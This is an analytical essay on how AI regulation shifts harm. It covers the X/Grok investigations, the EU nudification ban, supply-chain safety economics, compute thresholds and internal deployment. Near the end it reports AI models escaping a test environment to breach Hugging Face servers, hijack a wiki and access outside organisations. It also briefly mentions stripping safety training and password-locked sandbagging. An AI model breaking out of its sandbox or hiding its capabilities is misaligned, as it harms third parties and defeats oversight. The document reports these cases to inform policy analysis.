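Neither of the two main investigations into X has reached a decision. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by 14 October the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proving their age. This fault was unrelated to the Grok images, and X had corrected it. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding against X, and it promised an update by the end of the year.

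The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has published three of these assessments, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. As of 3 December the Commission had not decided. If it accepts that X could leave Grok out, any platform could report less harm by omitting a product.

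Even a decision against X would not reach separate apps that make fake nude images of people. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, the Digital Services Act can cover an AI tool built into a platform but not a standalone app of this kind.

### How the EU ban is drawn

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, includes a new ban meant to cover those apps. According to the European Commission, the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

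The European Union applies the ban to a provider if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it without much technical work and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A general image generator with good filters therefore remains legal even if someone occasionally defeats them, as long as the provider corrects the failures it learns about. Because the test concerns the AI system itself, the ban applies whether people reach the system through a social network, an app or a website, which closes the route that Grok's users had.

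The European Union's ban on intimate images covers only those that reveal intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity. It specifically excludes partly nude images in which the intimate parts are covered. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry showed people in "minimal attire", so the ban may not apply to them. A company could comply by letting its system edit a photo to show a stranger in a bikini, but not nude. If requests shifted from nude images to bikini images, total harm would probably fall, because a nude image is usually worse, but the victims would still suffer.

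Models that anyone can download leave another gap. A company that runs an app can quickly add a filter, but it cannot change the copies of a model that people already have on their own computers. The Omnibus therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. The ban on using such systems closes only part of this gap. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private individuals who use a system for personal purposes, so criminal law has to deal with them.

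Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When Parliament approved the ban in June, one national regulator said it was not yet clear how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide the work, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The Omnibus puts the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include Grok. National regulators will mostly oversee small apps that use someone else's model.

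Those small apps are the most likely to behave like XVideos and XNXX, because the apps have no reputation to protect and their owners may be abroad. Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The pornography study gives some support to that view, since half of the viewing in it was on sites that ignored the law. The ban has applied for only a few days, so any claim about where users will go is a prediction.

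### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In November 2025 Character.AI, one of the best-known services, stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Parents had sued the company over harm to their children, and California's governor had signed a law on companion chatbots a few weeks before the company announced the change, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was due to regulation.

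The closure was observed, but nobody seems to have measured where those teenagers went. Some presumably stopped, while others may have given a false age, joined a rival service or asked a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of service. Brown and colleagues note that Australian teenagers report using VPNs to get around their country's restrictions on social media. A companion chatbot is easier to replace than a social network because a teenager's friends don't have to move too, but someone who has talked to one character for months may not want a substitute.

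Whether closing the service helped depends on how harmful the alternatives are. If a rival service does three times as much harm to each teenager, the closure reduced total harm only if fewer than a third of the teenagers moved there. A large general-purpose chatbot might handle a suicidal teenager better than the original service did, but a small app with no safety staff would probably do worse.

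These numbers will be hard to get. The company that supplied the browsing data for the pornography study does not collect data from children's devices, and ethics boards are right to be cautious about tracking children. A survey of former users would be easier, though teenagers might not admit to lying about their age.

### Products that Europe gets late

Companies sometimes launch AI products in the EU months later than elsewhere, or not at all. Google's chatbot Bard, now Gemini, arrived there in July 2023, months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Apple announced in 2024 that it would hold back its iPhone AI features in the EU, blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and released them there in spring 2025. Meta paused its AI assistant's European launch in 2024 after the Irish regulator objected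 to its plan to train models on users' posts, and launched it in March 2025.

These delays actually happened, but they provide little evidence about AI safety rules because the companies were responding to data protection and competition laws. All three delays also ended before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

A late European launch causes leakage only if the delay changes what happens elsewhere, for example if a company puts off a safety improvement because it needs it only for Europe. No public evidence suggests that Google, Apple or Meta did this. Americans who used Bard in the spring of 2023 would have had it then whatever European regulators did, so the delay did not cause any harm they suffered. Europeans went without a useful product for some months and avoided its risks during that time.

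A product withheld from a region can also still reach people there. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The same licence let Europeans use products that other companies had built with those versions, so a European could use the model through a foreign app without dealing directly with Meta. This too is observed conduct, but nobody appears to have counted how many Europeans used the model this way or checked whether any were harmed.

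## To another company in the AI supply chain

A European who used Llama 3.2 through a foreign app relied on both Meta, which had trained the model, and the company that had built the app. When several companies contribute to one product, a safety rule on one of them can change how much work the others do.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how companies usually divide the work. The maker trains a general model on broad data, which can cost more than $100 million. A company that knows a particular field, called the adapter here, then fine-tunes the model by retraining it on its own data, which takes far less computing power. The maker usually keeps the model on its own servers, so the adapter uploads its data there and pays one fee for the fine-tuning and another for each use of the finished model. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants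 on OpenAI's models in this way. Lawyers and engineers spent six months preparing about 30,000 legal questions for one of these assistants, CoCounsel.

Both companies can make the product safer. If the maker trains the model not to help with crimes, every product built on it benefits. The adapter knows its field, so it is better placed to catch a court case that the model has invented. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that an AI system built for a single task usually had one tightly integrated chain of development, which makes responsibility easier to assign. It also describes a general reluctance to hold makers of general-purpose systems liable for harm caused by how other companies use them. That reluctance favours rules on adapters alone.

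### A game between the maker and the adapter

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what such a rule does. The regulator moves first and sets a floor, a minimum level of safety, for the maker, the adapter or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue from the product. Next the maker invests and brings the model to some level of safety, and finally the adapter adds to it. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Their profits are

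maker's profit = δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

adapter's profit = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level the maker reaches and β₁ is the level of the final product. The revenue per unit of safety is r, and the maker's share of it is δ. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. The cost depends on the square of the improvement, so each further step costs more than the one before.

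Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The adapter moves last, so its choice is solved first. It receives half of the revenue, so it adds safety until the next small increase would cost as much as it earns. It therefore adds (1 − δ)r ÷ 2c₁, or 0.25, whatever level the maker handed over. The maker does the same calculation and stops at δr ÷ 2c₀, also 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50 without any rule.

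Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the adapter alone, which is below the product's current safety level. With the floor in place, the maker can invest nothing and leave the adapter to bring the product from 0 to 0.49 by itself, which costs the adapter 0.49², or 0.2401. The adapter's half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays in business. The maker loses 0.005 in revenue but saves its whole investment of 0.0625.

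| Floor | Maker's level | Final product | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 on the adapter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.0400 |
| 0.49 on the adapter | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.60 on the adapter | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the maker, 1.00 on the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

With the floor of 0.49, the two companies together spend 0.2401 on safety instead of 0.125, but the product is slightly less safe. The spending achieves less because one company now has to take the expensive later steps that the two avoided when they shared the work.

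In this example, a floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. The worst case is just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the maker would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save, so it behaves as it did without the floor. A floor above 0.50 makes the product safer, but the adapter does nearly all the work and makes no profit. At 0.60, the maker contributes just enough to keep the adapter from withdrawing.

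According to the paper's theorem, in any game of this form where both companies receive some of the revenue, some floor on the adapter alone would make the product less safe than it would be without a rule. The proof sets the floor just below the level the product would have reached without a rule. The maker then gives up a tiny amount of revenue and saves a substantial cost. The range of floors that backfire narrows as the maker's share shrinks. If the maker receives a fifth of the revenue in the example, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire.

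The size of the effect also depends on whether the companies can renegotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' proof with a floor of 0.49, the companies choose the revenue split that gives the highest joint profit under the rule. The maker takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, nearly as much as before, and the adapter breaks even. The product still ends at 0.49, but the main effect is to move money from the adapter to the maker. An adapter with any bargaining power would resist this split. Backfiring also occurred in simulations with other bargaining rules.

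A maker usually supplies many adapters. In an example with three adapters, a floor on the adapters alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total across all three. Some people may also use the maker's model directly, and the game leaves them out. If the maker stopped at 0 instead of 0.25, there would be leakage, because those people would have a less safe model and a regulator who inspected only adapters would miss the change.

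### When the rule covers both companies

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Floors of 0.50 for the maker and 1.00 for the adapter double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits by a third. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as the companies share the revenue, there is always a pair of floors slightly above what they would do anyway that leaves both better off.

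The companies could not reach this outcome through a promise. If the maker keeps its side of the deal and reaches 0.50, the adapter earns 0.25 by bringing the product to 1.00 as agreed, but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. The adapter would therefore break its promise, leaving the maker with 0.125, less than it would earn with no deal. The floors remove this incentive, which may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

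### A later model without backfiring

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one maker that supplies several competing adapters and finds that a safety floor on the adapters does not backfire. The floor changes nothing if it is below what they would do anyway, and otherwise it makes the product safer. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost curve and its treatment of competition and bargaining.

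The order of events probably matters a lot. In the earlier model, the companies agree on the split before the maker starts work, so a maker that does less keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the maker does its safety work first and then negotiates a fee with each adapter. Adapters will pay more for a model that leaves them less to do, and a strict floor increases the work they want to avoid, so the maker has a reason to do more.

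Tsoy's model also suggests that rules covering only the maker can fail to make products safer. Suppose the adapters want their products to have 100 units of safety training. If the maker supplies 30, they add 70. If a rule forces the maker to supply 60, they add 40, and the product is as safe as before. A required minimum for the maker makes the product safer only if it exceeds the 100 units the adapters wanted. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, however, an adapter that faces no minimum of its own always adds the same amount, so any increase that a rule forces on the maker also makes the product safer.

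Neither paper tests its model on data, so both results are predictions. Real contracts fall somewhere between those the two papers assume. A small company that pays a published price for each use of an AI model cannot bargain over its compliance costs, while a large one may be able to. A small company might switch to a competing maker, but both papers' main models include only one maker. Both also assume that the regulator catches every violation. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the adapters bear all the costs of accidents, such as lost reputation, though an extension that makes the maker liable gives similar results.

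The earlier model assumes that customers pay more for safer products. If they don't, the maker has little reason to invest in safety without a rule, so a floor on the adapter can't reduce that investment much. The warning therefore applies most to harms that makers already work to prevent, just as the theory of neglected tasks applies most to companies with sensible safety programmes.

### Who becomes the provider

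The EU's AI Act puts duties on several companies in the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. For example, one company may train a language model, a second may use it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer may buy the tool. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the second company will have the heaviest duties, which start in December 2027.

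*Article 25* of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the supply chain, lists three ways a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system. The EU's Omnibus specifies what the first provider must still do in those cases.

| What the customer does | Who has the provider's duties | What the first provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a high-risk system as sold | First provider | All the provider's duties |
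| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | Customer, unless a contract allocates the duties otherwise | Cooperation |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | Customer | Cooperation |
| Turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use | Customer | Cooperation, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use |

Cooperation means giving the new provider technical documentation, telling it about known limitations and failures, and letting it test the system where necessary.

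The last row depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant and prohibits, in the manual, any use that would make it a high-risk system. If an employer uses it to rank job applicants anyway, the employer becomes the provider. The duty to assess the system's risks then moves to the employer, which knows less than the seller about how the assistant works, and the seller doesn't have to hand over any documentation.

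Yew and colleagues expect providers to use this option and to deliberately consider few of the ways customers might use a product. A narrow purpose also reduces the testing a provider has to do. They expect customers, in turn, to keep their changes small so that they remain deployers. A customer might steer a model with written instructions and a few examples instead of retraining it, then argue that it has not substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

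Both are predictions, but data protection law offers a precedent. The EU's rules put most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides how to use personal data. Yew and colleagues cite a case in which students wanted information about their data and Microsoft argued that their school was the controller. But a school is unlikely to know what a software company's servers record.

A company can also rule out a use honestly. If it has never tested its assistant on job applications, it should tell customers not to use it for them. Some employers will comply, which reduces harm, but if others use it anyway, the statement only moves the responsibility to them. A regulator could distinguish these cases by checking whether the seller knows that customers rank applicants with the product and keeps selling to them.

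### Contracts and terms of use

The Omnibus also requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Act encourages the AI Office to draft voluntary terms for these agreements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes existing templates, including clauses written with the European Commission's support for public bodies that buy AI. Templates can help a small company that would otherwise have to accept a large supplier's terms.

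The text makes no exception here for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, but such a supplier is unlikely to sign an agreement that supports that use. If it refuses, the provider of the hiring tool would have to find another model or break the supplier's terms.

Some AI makers already assign part of the safety work to customers in their public terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, education and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to check certain advice and decisions that affect consumers in fields such as law and healthcare. The companies did adopt these terms, but that is not evidence that the AI Act caused them to, since a careful company might want the same conditions without it.

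These policies also may not release the makers from their duty to cooperate. The Act's exception covers a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use, whereas these policies allow sensitive uses if a person reviews the result. A tool that ranks applicants can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision.

As with any human reviewer, the customer's staff reduce harm only if they actually read each case, which the maker cannot easily check. If they don't, the contract changes who is to blame without reducing the harm.

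Contracts also have limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that naming a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for parts it cannot control. It also notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to makers of defective software and components. A contract clause between a maker and an adapter would not normally bind an injured customer. A maker that could face such a customer's claim therefore has a reason to keep working on safety even when another company has the regulatory duty.

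### When a modified model counts as a new one

The same question arises when a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the Act does not settle who is responsible for a model after another company has modified it. The European Commission's guidelines address this by treating the modifying company as the model's provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

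The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that limit is 10^25 operations, which is also the threshold for systemic risk. Very few companies that adapt a model will use that much. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies making small modifications should not be unduly burdened.

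This is sensible for a law firm that teaches a model its house style, and it leaves the model duties with the company best able to perform them. But compute measures how much work a modifier did, not what the work achieved. Researchers including Simon Lermen reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single graphics processor and less than $200 for each model. This took far less than a third of the original compute but changed the risk a great deal. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports Hacker and Holweg's proposal to classify modifications by type instead. They would treat heavy fine-tuning and attempts to break a model's safeguards as substantial, and light fine-tuning and written instructions as insubstantial.

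A maker can also give up the duties for the model itself. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the maker keeps these duties when another company builds a system on its model, unless the maker has explicitly excluded the EU market. The Llama 3.2 licence probably doesn't meet this condition, because it makes an exception for other companies' products.

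### Models that anyone can download

A maker that publishes its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can no longer correct the copies people already have, watch for misuse, or block a customer. Anyone can run the weights without the maker's filters and retrain them.

Safeguards trained into the model are passed on with its weights, but the Llama 2 result shows how cheaply a user can remove them. Under the one-third test, a user who does this does not become the model's provider. The maker remains the provider of the version it released, and in practice nobody has a provider's duties for the altered version. A company that builds a high-risk system on the altered model still has the duties for that system.

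The written-agreement rule also fits downloadable models poorly. It exempts most components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. The maker of a downloadable model is therefore supposed to agree terms with every provider that puts it into a high-risk system, even if it doesn't know who they are. The licence might serve as the agreement, but standard licences don't usually promise technical help.

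A maker that gives its model away may earn nothing from the products built on it. In the game by Laufer and colleagues, the maker's share of revenue is then zero, and so is its investment, δr ÷ 2c₀, with or without a rule. A floor on adapters therefore could not reduce the maker's investment. Real makers do train safeguards into open models, since they care about their reputation and may sell other products, but a floor on adapters gives them no reason to do more.

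Most harm from altered open models is probably residual, because companies published weights before the AI Act applied and have commercial reasons to do so. The harm would count as displacement if a rule led a company to publish a model it would otherwise have kept on its servers, for instance because the Act sets lighter duties for some open models.

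## Outside the rule's definitions: thresholds, exemptions and internal use

A company can also keep the same product, location and suppliers and change only the product's legal category. Yew and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that people drove as a car but that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under US law, because the Environmental Protection Agency set looser requirements for light trucks than for passenger cars.

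Suppose a rule covers products that cause 1,000 units of harm a year. One company's product causes 100 of those units, and the company gets it moved into an uncovered category without making it safer. Measured harm falls by 100 and unmeasured harm rises by 100, so the leakage rate is 1. An authority that counts only covered products will report a 10% improvement, although nobody is safer. Relabelling doesn't usually add harm, so it rarely leaves people worse off than having no rule would, but it can cancel the rule's benefit.

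### Three routes out of the AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort avoision of the EU's AI Act by how much of the Act a company escapes. A company that gets outside the Act's scope escapes all of it, and one that qualifies for an exemption escapes all or part of it. A company can also stay under the Act but move into a category with lighter duties.

A company outside the EU could try to stay outside the scope of the EU AI Act by running its AI system abroad and showing the output to an employee there, who then makes a decision about someone in the EU. The Act would cover the company if people in the EU used the system's output, but the company could argue that only the employee's decision reached the EU. That argument may well fail in court because, according to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wrote this provision to prevent circumvention.

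A company might label commercial work as research, which the Act exempts, and later reuse the results in a product. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

Their example for categories is education, where the Act classes some AI systems as high-risk and imposes heavier duties on them than on even the riskiest general-purpose models. A company could therefore describe its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. If a school then uses it to mark exams, the provider's duties may pass to the school.

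Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines for breaking the Act are far larger, so a company that wants to avoid the compliance costs has reason to do so legally.

These cases are still hypotheses, since nobody seems to have documented a company taking any of the three routes because of the Act. There is more evidence on compute thresholds, on models that companies use but don't release, and on a New York City hiring law that has applied since 2023.

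### What the laws count

A threshold makes relabelling simple in principle, because one number decides the category. The main AI laws all use training compute.

| Law | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^23 operations | General-purpose model, if it can generate language, images or video |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Presumed to carry systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Frontier model |
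| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Frontier model |

The lowest threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines, while the 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as the size of its training data. A provider above the threshold can also contest the classification. The two state laws have no comparable way to cover an individual model below their thresholds.

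The AI Act's preamble counts all the computing meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California also counts a developer's retraining of an earlier model, according to a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computing a model does each time somebody uses it.

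### How a dangerous model can have a low count

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 8 × 10^25 operations, spends 10^24 generating answers from it, and trains a small model on those answers with another 3 × 10^24. The small model's count is 4 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model far above it. The preamble's list doesn't include the compute that trained the large model. If the developer also sells the large model in Europe, it has systemic-risk duties for that model and will have tested many of the same abilities. If it uses the large model only internally, the only model it puts on the market is below the threshold.

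Fine-tuning adds little to a model's compute count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. The count for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would rise to about 9.1 × 10^24, even if the fine-tuning taught it to write malicious software.

Using more compute to run a model can also make it more capable, without changing its training compute. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of five. If someone runs it ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. This works best on tasks where a right answer is easy to recognise, such as hacking, where the attacker can try each result.

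Every year, developers learn to train equally good models with less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Most of the risk that goes uncounted this way is residual. Companies distil models to make them cheaper to run, and they use more computing per answer to improve the answers. They would do both even without a threshold. The harm is displaced only if a company chose a technique to stay under the threshold, or used it more than it would have if there were no threshold.

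Developers could also split a training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated this under a proposed monitoring scheme. It found that 101 sites, each too small for the scheme to cover, could together match the compute used to train GPT-4, and 625 could match that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Over a slow connection, reaching 10^25 operations this way costs about three times as much as in one data centre. A developer that knowingly hides a run above the threshold is breaking the law, but Yew and colleagues suggest that spreading training over many devices could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing its total compute.

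### Models near the lines

Companies now rarely publish their training compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* collects figures for four well-known models. DeepSeek and Meta reported the figures for their own models, and the research group Epoch AI estimated those for the two OpenAI models.

| Model | Training compute | Compared with the EU line (10^25) | Compared with the state line (10^26) |
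|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | One third | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 times | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 times | 66% |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, OpenAI's main model of 2025 used too little training compute to count as a frontier model in California. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but releasing a new model of GPT-5's size would not trigger the duties that apply to frontier model releases. The strongest models of 2026 may well exceed 10^26 operations, though outsiders can't check.

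DeepSeek-V3 fell below the EU's training-compute threshold, yet R1, a model built on it and released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests. The AI Act is unlikely to be the reason V3 used so little compute. US export controls had limited the Chinese company's access to advanced chips, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models were still months away.

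Staying under a threshold is easiest for a developer that would otherwise end up just above it. One that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations could get below the EU threshold by cutting 17%, which would probably make little difference to the model. At GPT-5's size, it would have to cut 85%. If companies respond to the threshold, there should be an unusual number of models just below it. Economists look for this kind of bunching in other fields. In France, where many duties for employers begin at 50 workers, unusually many firms have 49. The same test isn't possible for AI yet because there are too few models of this size and too few published figures.

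Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. The office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that the Commission hasn't published the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether it questioned companies with models just under the threshold. CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office plans to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough.

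### A cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede these weaknesses but argue that the alternatives are worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while any threshold sets a sharp cutoff, so a useful threshold has to be a compromise between what matters and what regulators can measure.

Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so it can work out its duties in advance. Inspectors can compare the figure with the number of chips a company runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that few companies can do training runs at the frontier, and only once or twice a year each, so the rule affects almost no one else.

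A threshold based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely than one based on the size of its training run, but a company could manipulate it more easily. The company could publish only the tests on which its model looks weak. Yew and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contained a password. This kind of training would not help a company evade a threshold based on size, because it does not make the training run look smaller.

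I think the defence is sound as long as the threshold only decides whom to examine first. A false alarm then means some paperwork for a company and perhaps an unnecessary round of tests. Missing a model that needed examining is more serious, and how serious depends on whether anyone checks models below the threshold. The Commission can do this because it has the power to designate individual models. In California and New York, a developer whose models all stay under 10^26 has no duties under these laws, however capable the models are.

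### Research and open-source exemptions

The AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Lawmakers wanted to protect science, but the text doesn't clearly exclude commercial research from these exemptions, and at AI companies the same people often do research and build products.

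Yew and colleagues describe how this could go wrong without anyone lying. A company moves a project into its research division, where the Act doesn't apply. It knows that datasets and models tend to move from research into products, and does nothing to prevent this. Whatever reaches customers should then be subject to the Act's duties, but the company may not have kept the records they require.

The Act has two exemptions for open-source AI. Systems under a free and open-source licence fall outside the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. General-purpose models are partly exempt if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that these providers don't have to prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies that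 build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

The Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence precisely. Yew and colleagues worry about "open-washing", where a company claims the exemption but shares little, for instance by publishing a model too expensive for almost anyone else to run. The Commission has since closed part of this gap with guidelines that deny the exemption to providers that make money from the model, according to CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

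The open-source exemption is probably a weak reason to publish a model, because it saves a developer some documents while publishing gives competitors the weights for free. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have the full duties, as the European Commission confirms. At most, a developer can combine the exemption with the compute threshold by publishing a model trained with just under 10^25 operations. Such a model avoids both the documentation and the systemic-risk duties, and nobody can correct it once people have copies.

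### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models when they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" unreleased model. OpenAI later said that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed part.

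According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal team had noticed in late May that models in testing could reach the open internet. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

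These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before its maker releases it, but laws differ on whether they cover unreleased models.

| Law | A model its maker uses but doesn't release |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for AI systems | Probably covered, because putting a system "into service" includes a company's own use |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Disputed |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use and send the state summaries; the duty to publish a report on a model starts at release |
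| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California |

The dispute about the EU's rules depends on a few definitions. The duties for general-purpose models apply only to companies that put a model on the market. As Huxiu points out, the Act's definition of such a model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a company that never releases a model has no duty to test it, secure it or report incidents.

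Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues instead that the Act can cover internal use. The Act doesn't explicitly exclude it, and its definition of an AI system doesn't distinguish between systems for customers and systems for staff. The research exemption covers activity before a system goes into service, so it should end once employees start using the system for ordinary work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that using AI to speed up the development of commercial products shouldn't count as scientific research.

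That argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The Act's preamble treats a model as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system that it sells or puts into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. Whether the exception covers a model that writes code and runs experiments for the next product therefore depends largely on whether that work is essential to providing the product. There is no ruling on this yet. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) advises companies not to assume that AI kept in-house is out of scope.

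Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that future incidents may not be reportable. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, as well as an internal model. Had the internal model acted alone, the duty to report would have been much harder to establish. OpenAI has since filed a report about another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that neither the company nor the Commission has said whether the duty covers unreleased models.

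The AI Office may have to settle the question soon. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the breaches after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers quoted on the case think the research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority.

Lawmakers elsewhere are making rules apply earlier. An Illinois measure, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, includes developing a model as a trigger. But Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on release.

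### Do release rules keep models inside longer?

If duties start at release, a company can postpone them by using a model internally for longer. Its staff still benefit from the model, particularly if it helps them build the next one. But the people at risk if the model escapes or is stolen have less protection than its future customers would. A Senate bill that would require approval before release could strengthen the incentive to delay release.

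The incentive to delay release depends on what the company gives up by waiting. Suppose a model would earn €200 million a month and complying with the rules costs €10 million at release. No company would wait six months just to defer that cost, because it would lose €1.2 billion in revenue to save about €500,000, at a 10% annual cost of capital.

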